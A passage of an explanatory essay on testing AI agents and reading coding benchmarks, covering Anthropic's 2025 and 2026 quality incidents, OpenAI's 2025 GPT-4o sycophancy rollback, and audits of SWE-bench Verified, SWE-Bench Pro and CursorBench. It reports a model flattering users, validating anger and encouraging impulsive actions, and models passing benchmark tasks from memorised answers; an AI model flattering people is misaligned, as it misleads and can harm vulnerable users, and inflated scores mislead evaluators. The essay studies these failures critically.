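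Their remedy is a behavioural evaluation, which checks one observable action, such as whether the agent asks a question before starting on a vague request, or runs the validator after editing a build file. For the shop, a test might check that the agent verifies identity before it pays. If that test fails, the engineers know what went wrong and which instructions to look at first.

Mullen and Gunderman's sample test asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if the agent used web search. By Anthropic's reasoning, it should be paired with a test in which the agent should answer without searching. Leaving out the second test is harmless in a short demonstration, but the engineers also suggest letting a language model rewrite the agent's instructions until a failing test passes, while the other tests protect existing behaviour. If no test covers needless searching,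 an instruction to always search the web would pass.

They advise against blocking a code change because of a single failed run, and prefer to track pass rates over large batches. They say the purpose of a test suite is to give developers confidence that a change hasn't made the agent worse overall, "not to celebrate when you make the agent 2% better".

Google's engineers and Anthropic disagree about when to start testing an agent. Mullen and Gunderman see little point in evaluations until the agent can do routine work on its own code, and would rely on instinct and daily use until then. Anthropic says to start early, because a team that waits has to work out its success criteria from a live system. Yet Anthropic began developing its coding tool, Claude Code, with feedback from employees and users. It added tests later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for harder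 ones such as over-engineering. The right time probably depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Developers can delay tests for an experimental coding tool that only they use, but an agent that pays out money needs them before it has customers.

As Mullen and Gunderman say, behavioural tests don't replace tests of the whole job. The refund agent could verify identity, read the policy, ask sensible questions and still refund the wrong order.

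### Combining offline tests with live evidence

Everything so far is an offline evaluation, which a team runs on stored tasks without real users. It is fast and repeatable, and no customer suffers when the agent fails. But it covers only situations that someone thought of, and the system under test may differ from the one that customers use. Teams therefore combine it with other methods. For the refund agent, each would provide something different:

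| Method | What the shop can learn | What the shop can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Whether a change broke a known task, before release | Requests outside the set, and faults in the live system |
| A/B test | Whether customers behave differently with the new version | The reason, and any harm that the chosen measure doesn't count |
| Production monitoring | How often payments, errors and handovers occur at full scale | Whether each refund was correct, since live requests have no answer key |
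| User feedback | Problems that nobody expected, with real examples | Customers who leave quietly or receive money by mistake |
| Expert use | An odd tone or a subtle fault that no script checks for | Rare faults, and the true rate of common ones |

An A/B test randomly assigns customers to different versions and compares the outcomes. It provides the best evidence that a change caused an effect, but it's slow. Suppose 2% of customers complain about the current agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%, the shop would need about 14,000 customers on each version. With 1,000 requests a day, split evenly, the test would take four weeks.

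The shop would run its offline tests on every change and release promising versions to a small group of customers. It would then watch the live figures and turn each new kind of failure into another offline task. Anthropic compares this to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every layer of protection has holes, but one layer catches failures that slip through another. This works only if the holes are in different places. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of failures that got through several layers.

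### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the reports to three faults in the systems that run its models, rather than to any change in the models.

The first problem began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

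The other two faults affected how Claude picked its words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks from the most likely ones. A misconfiguration on some of the chips occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. Separately, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes dropped the top one. A workaround had hidden this second fault for months before engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

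Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and performance measures didn't pick up the decline users described. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass the task. Another is that sending a small share of runs to the wrong server would have changed the score very little. If 0.8% of the runs in a 500-task test had gone to the wrong server, four tasks would have been affected. At 16%, 80 tasks would have been affected, and if one in ten of those had failed as a result, the score would have dropped by 1.6 points, less than the variation researchers have found between identical runs of SWE-bench Verified.

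Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. The complaints seemed inconsistent because the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware.

Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, running quality tests continuously on its production systems, and adding a check for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn. He saw no sign of unit tests, which check one small piece of code for an exact result, and thought Anthropic was just relying more on evaluations.

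Hearn has a point about the dropped token. The most likely token should always be among the candidates, and a program can check that directly, without judging the quality of Claude's essays. But the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A unit test might easily have passed while customers were still getting bad answers.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

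The following spring brought more complaints, this time mainly about Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reported on them for Fortune on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to three changes to the product. The API was unaffected, so benchmarks run through it would not have shown the problem.

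The first change, on 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Anthropic judged the extra speed worth the loss in quality, but users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company restored the higher one.

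The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for each edit remain available. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. The program should have done this once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

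This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which never happens in a test that starts each trial afresh and runs it without a break. Starting afresh keeps one trial from affecting the next, but it also removes the conditions that caused this failure. Daily use by staff didn't help much either. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

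The third change came with Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. When engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

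A drop of that size is very hard to detect on a small test. Three points is about one task out of 40, or 15 out of 500. With 500 tasks, a team that compares the two versions task by task can distinguish the drop from sampling error if the versions' results differ on no more than about 59 tasks. A small set of real failures is a good way to begin, as Anthropic's guide advises, but a mature product needs a much larger set.

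Whenever Anthropic changes Claude Code's instructions, it now runs a broad set of tests on each affected model and checks the effect of individual lines. It gives changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial period and releases them gradually. More of its staff will use the same version of the program as the public. These repairs are sensible, but the 2025 fixes focused on the servers, while the 2026 faults were in the product built on top of them. The next failure may well come from somewhere else. Both times, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it, and the company thanked those who had sent in specific, reproducible examples.

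### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI counted some evidence in the update's favour that should have counted against it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff tried the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Then a small share of ChatGPT's users tried the model in an A/B test.

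Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good judgement. OpenAI says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Only some of the expert testers had doubts. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned any of that research into a test that an update had to pass. It gave good offline and A/B results more weight than a few people's impressions.

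The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended and changed its instructions as a stopgap. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The cause helps explain why the A/B test was so little use. During training, OpenAI uses several signals to judge a model's answers and rewards the good ones. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test also included these ratings among its measures. Because training had already pushed the model towards answers that people approve of, their approval in the test was a poor check on that training.

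The changes had also looked beneficial one at a time. Combining them seems to have caused the problem, as it partly did with Anthropic's word limits a year later, so a team that tests each change separately still has to test the finished product.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company tested candidate versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI built many versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people with over-the-top language.

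OpenAI's account and the Times's don't quite agree. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests. OpenAI has an interest in the milder version, and the Times doesn't name the employees.

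Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic, arguing that researchers make progress by improving measurable scores and so find it hard to hold back a model over someone's bad feeling when it looks better on perhaps hundreds of signals. Lambert adds that models with odd quirks are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them.

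One bad outcome doesn't prove that experts should always win such arguments, and nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. But OpenAI could have delayed the release to test the experts' objection, which would have been less drastic than cancelling it. After the launch, one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Running a few dozen bad ideas like that on the old and new versions would have shown how often each one praised them. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

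OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good, and will include sycophancy tests in its release process. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

Going back to the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. According to the Times, that version, known as GG, had come out in late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older model would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

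OpenAI's monitoring of live conversations wouldn't have revealed how much harm this was doing, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute those cases to HH, which was the default for only a few days, but they show how much a company can miss when it monitors only for problems it already expects.

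### The numbers that teams are judged by

Goodhart's law applies inside companies too. A launch chart can mislead customers, and a bad internal target can mislead the people who set it.

Suppose the headphone shop judges its team by the share of customers who click thumbs-up. Of every 100 requests, the agent should pay 75 and refuse 25. Among customers who get their money, 80% click thumbs-up, compared with 30% of those who don't. An agent that makes every decision correctly gets a thumbs-up from 67.5% of customers (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 30%), while an agent that pays everyone gets one from 80%. The worse agent would win an A/B test by 12.5 points, and testing on more customers would only make the shop more confident in the wrong conclusion. The team could end up with the worse agent without intending to, just by always shipping the version with the higher score.

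The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares such decisions to reinforcement learning. A company that releases an update only if more users return is rewarding retention through its choice of releases, even if no engineer has trained the model to keep people talking. The pressure toward retention is much weaker than in real training because there are few decisions. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. But each decision affects everyone who uses the product, and the updates build on one another.

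OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. It says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. People often do return because a chatbot is useful, but they also return to one that flatters them or that they have come to depend on, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The result doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but it does make heavy use a doubtful measure of success.

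Lambert attributes the model's flattery to an error in training and evaluation, not to a deliberate attempt by OpenAI to keep its users. People who train models' behaviour at several AI companies told him they weren't thinking about retention at all. That may be true of the trainers, but they weren't the only people involved. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team, whose head, Nick Turley, was overseeing the update. Even if the trainers never thought about retention, the company could still have chosen, from the several candidates they produced, the one that users came back to most.

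OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and outside experts found it safer, but some users complained that it was colder. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

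## How well public scores predict product quality

People outside an AI company can't see its product tests or usage figures, so they often judge a product by the public scores of the model inside it. A score's validity is the degree to which it supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

Suppose a model resolves 80% of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repair tasks from Python projects. A reader could draw any of these conclusions:

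| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model fixed most of these bugs | The tests accept correct repairs and reject wrong ones |
| It can fix most bugs of this kind | It hadn't seen the answers, and these bugs resemble others |
| Projects would accept its repairs | Code that passes the tests is also good enough to keep |
| It will improve our software | Writing code is what holds our software back |

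Each conclusion also requires the conditions in the rows above it, so "this model will improve our software" needs much more support than "this model fixes these bugs". A launch post may nevertheless lead readers to think it has shown both.

### SWE-bench Verified from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original benchmark often failed correct fixes. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

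OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably trained on the public code behind the tasks and that the benchmark covered a narrow range of work. Most of the repairs were also small. The screeners expected a developer to need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

AI companies made SWE-bench Verified scores a standard figure in launch posts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

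OpenAI audited 138 problems, or 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the problem under another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One SymPy task, for instance, describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

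The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI picked the 138 because o3 struggled with them, so tests that reject correct repairs should be far more common there than among the other 362. The audit did not check those 362 for tests that accept wrong repairs, so the true share of faulty tasks is probably above 16%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

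Even if only 16% of the problems are faulty, comparisons between the best models are unreliable. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the leading model already had 80.9%. But a model can pass some of them if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in six months.

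OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did both for one task when the prompt gave only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, but OpenAI checked the worst cases for leaks. The results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

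In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same, saying that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability. The audit supports that claim for gains near the top of the scale, but not for a gap as large as the one between 40% and 75%. The 82 faulty problems can't produce a 35-point gap on their own, and both models would probably have trained on the same public code.

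### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. According to Scale Labs, which publishes it, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences are meant to deter companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups.

The day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient, whereas OpenAI had emphasized tests that were too strict. One task requires a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply an address. In another, a correct solution fails because the tests date from when the project's "is not one of" operator wrongly behaved like "is one of". A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

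Datacurve, which was launching a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also found serious problems with SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve stood to gain from that result, but OpenAI later reached a similar one despite having an interest in defending its recommendation.

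OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public set), while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. This is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, but the reviewers would have missed any broken task that the filter didn't flag. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when its hidden test required two.

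The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain part of this. The human engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, though the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Unless the 30% is too high, the rest must come from models guessing or remembering unstated requirements. Either way, the score contains errors in both directions, and adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it.

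OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. Artificial Analysis had included a selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the coding index it started in May 2026, but dropped them in June. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, it added DeepSWE that month, replaced it with a benchmark called FrontierCode in October, and switched to a new version of FrontierCode in November. The leading models already have near-perfect scores on the newer SWE-Bench Pro V2, so very few of its tasks can be impossible, but its tests could still be lenient.

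### Whether projects would accept the code

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what the code does. The maintainers of an open-source project also care whether others can read and extend the code. They review each proposed change, called a pull request, and merge it into the project if they approve.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) considers whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real reported problems. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

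The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds, so METR didn't expect any model to reach 100%. It treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower than they did on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. A model with a test score of 60% and average gaps would have an adjusted score of about 36%, and maintainers would accept its work on about a quarter of the tasks.

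Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other rejections were more serious, because the patch broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Even when METR counted any patch that a maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still roughly half of those from the automated tests, so strictness about style doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Claude models on code quality, which a buyer comparing test scores wouldn't have known.

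Readers can't assume that the 24-point gap applies to every score. Each model had a single attempt, while a human programmer would get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and the problems were old and came from only three projects. Newer models may also do better. However, METR favoured the models in one way by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

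The study is less clear about progress. From older to newer models, the maintainers' verdicts improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, responded by building the maintainer's decision into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of those faults scores zero. In one task, the model had to send all warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines directly. A user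 would see no difference, but the patch failed because a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest.

On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, the best result at the time. Cognition sells a product that competes on these abilities, so its claim to have the most accurate ranking needs outside confirmation. But a FrontierCode score is better evidence than a SWE-bench score of whether projects would accept a model's work, because FrontierCode's graders look for much of what maintainers look for.

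### From accepted code to software that people use

A company can accept a lot of AI-written code without producing much more software. An early sign of this came in 2025, when METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. The best models at the time could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

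To keep up, the company sent many changes through AI review and automatic approval, and human reviewers approved more changes without comment. Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests merged stayed about the same. Reversals of earlier changes rose to 1.4 times their previous level per developer, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the share later reversed fell by about a fifth. This is only somewhat encouraging, because people reverse a change when they notice a problem, and they were now looking less closely. The increase in pull requests also may not reflect an equal increase in useful work.

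*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, and compared the two groups before and after adoption. It measured coding activity by the number of commits, or saved sets of changes. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

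The gains shrank at every later step. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reports that the 180% increase in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the work between writing code and releasing it, and AI can't easily replace them. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can take the place of another. The estimate here is 0.25, which is low. A standard formula shows what that implies. Let A be the work that AI does and H the work that people do, set both to 1 at the start, and assume for illustration that they matter equally:

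output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by about 24%. Even if A rises without limit, output rises by only 26%. A model with a far better coding score would then add almost nothing until the company also sped up the work people still did, such as reviews and decisions about what to build.

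Neither study tests whether benchmark scores predict outcomes. He and colleagues followed one company over time, and Demirer and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who didn't. A direct test would give similar teams models with different scores, keep everything else the same and compare the software they released. The comparison of three generations of tools comes closest, since the models probably improved from one generation to the next and the gains grew too. But the tools also changed, from autocomplete that suggests the next few lines to autonomous agents that take on whole tasks, so the larger gains can't be attributed to better models alone.

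### When rankings hold up

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, called them "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine. Hardt thinks they are fundamentally broken, yet they have driven progress. A bad test can still be useful if it ranks models correctly despite inaccurate scores, because someone choosing between two models often needs only the ranking.

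Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) provides a small example. The new version has stricter grading and larger tasks than version 1.1, with model solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition published results for six AI models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
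| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

A model's score can fall by more than half when the tasks get harder, but the ranking of the models was more stable. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, 12 kept their order. The other three reversed because SWE-2 fell from third to last, and it had originally led each of the models that passed it by three points or less.

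SWE-2, Cognition's own model, may have improved most on the kinds of task in version 1.1, or it may be weaker on large tasks. The table doesn't have enough information to tell which explanation is right.

Two versions of one benchmark ought to agree, as the same company designed both. Different benchmarks are a harder test. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results for seven models on four of them:

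| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% | 67.5% | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% | 37.7% | 81.5% | 7.6% |

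A rank correlation measures how far two lists agree on order. It is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The usual formula, for n models, uses the difference d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For FrontierCode and DeepSWE, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/336, or about 0.54. Across all six pairs of benchmarks, the correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.82. That looks like fair agreement, but much of it comes from SWE-1.7, which is last on every test. Without SWE-1.7 the range is 0.26 to 0.71. The benchmarks agree about which model is clearly the weakest and agree much less about the others. (This is one company's choice of models and tests, and another choice could give quite different correlations.)

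Two models that look about equal on one benchmark can also differ widely on a harder one. SWE-2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where six of the seven models score between 88% and 93%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, Astra solves more than twice as many tasks as SWE-2.

### Trends and single products

Public scores predict product quality best over longer periods. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% at the benchmark's release to 80.9% about 18 months later. Sampling error can't explain a rise that large, and neither can faulty tests alone. The other evidence also shows improvement. METR's maintainers accepted more work from newer models, and each generation of tools in Demirer and colleagues' data brought larger gains in coding.

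Comparing scores over time still requires the same setup. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It reran the important models because comparing old results with new ones would have made the upgrade look like progress in the models.

Scores are a much weaker guide to whether a model suits one particular product. Even among the tests Anthropic chose for its November 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model differed by task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on FrontierCode 2.0 by 49.1% to 41.1%, although Fable ran at a higher effort setting. Carbon won on a test of business automation by 53.9% to 51.4%.

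The launch chart also reported two kinds of scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Fable met the written requirements more often than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 was rated slightly higher in head-to-head comparisons, at 1,800 points to 1,785. The winner depended on the grading method, even though the models, tasks and publisher were the same. A firm that wants an assistant to write client reports would first have to decide which method is closer to what its clients care about, and then test both models on its own reports.

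## When an internal test becomes an advertisement

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and customers can choose which company's model the agent uses. Cursor built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' work to find out which models work best in the editor. In 2026 it published the results as a leaderboard, and both Cursor and Anthropic have used the scores to promote models.

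### How CursorBench works

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Cursor's reasons. Its researchers had found that public benchmark scores often correlated only loosely with a model's usefulness in practice. SWE-bench consists mainly of isolated bug fixes, and many Terminal-Bench tasks are abstract puzzles, such as working out chess moves. Public benchmarks also give more detailed instructions than real users do, and models may have trained on the answers. The graders mostly ignore readability, speed, cost and the agent's behaviour during a session.

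Cursor builds CursorBench tasks from its engineers' sessions with an agent. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, according to the essay *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). The request becomes the task, and the engineer's submitted code becomes the reference answer, though an AI grader can accept solutions that differ from it. Cursor refreshes the set every two to three months.

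In one task, an engineer complains that a job succeeded on its second and third attempts but the program still reported a failure. The agent gets this complaint, a pointer to the code, and server logs that also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a build tool, which rewrites the code so that an error from an earlier attempt carries over to later ones. Another task contains only an error trace and the word "fix". The median request is 390 characters long. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench.

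Cursor tests every model in a copy of its product, with the prompts and tools that customers get. A score is therefore better evidence of how a model will do in Cursor than of how it would do in another company's harness. Cursor also uses smaller tests to check particular behaviors, such as whether the agent leaves the code unchanged when the user has only asked a question.

Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live users to catch cases where the automated grader and developers disagree. In March 2026 it published a chart comparing CursorBench scores with its online measures, and argued that CursorBench's rankings matched users' experience better than public benchmarks did. This comparison is the most important evidence for CursorBench, but Cursor produced both sets of numbers and outsiders can't check them.

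### From engineering tool to leaderboard

When Cursor announced CursorBench-3 that month, TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* described it as a tool for the company's engineering and research teams. In the forum thread *Where can we find CursorBench perf data?*, a user asked Cursor to publish results for more models, partly to see whether the scores matched their impression of a model they disliked.

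Other developers complained that they couldn't tell what CursorBench measured. In some comparisons, Cursor had also put rival models into groups, such as "Fast Frontier", and shown only the best of each group. Cursor discloses more on its leaderboard, where it names each model and effort setting, lists the changes between versions, and warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. Epoch AI now republishes the leaderboard's scores but doesn't run the test itself.

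By then Cursor was also using the test to sell its own models. Cursor made Composer 2, released in March, by further training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in its own harness, on tasks meant to resemble its users' work. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, behind GPT-5.4 at 63.9% and ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2%. In Cursor's harness, the extra training added 25.3 points to Kimi K2.5's score on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

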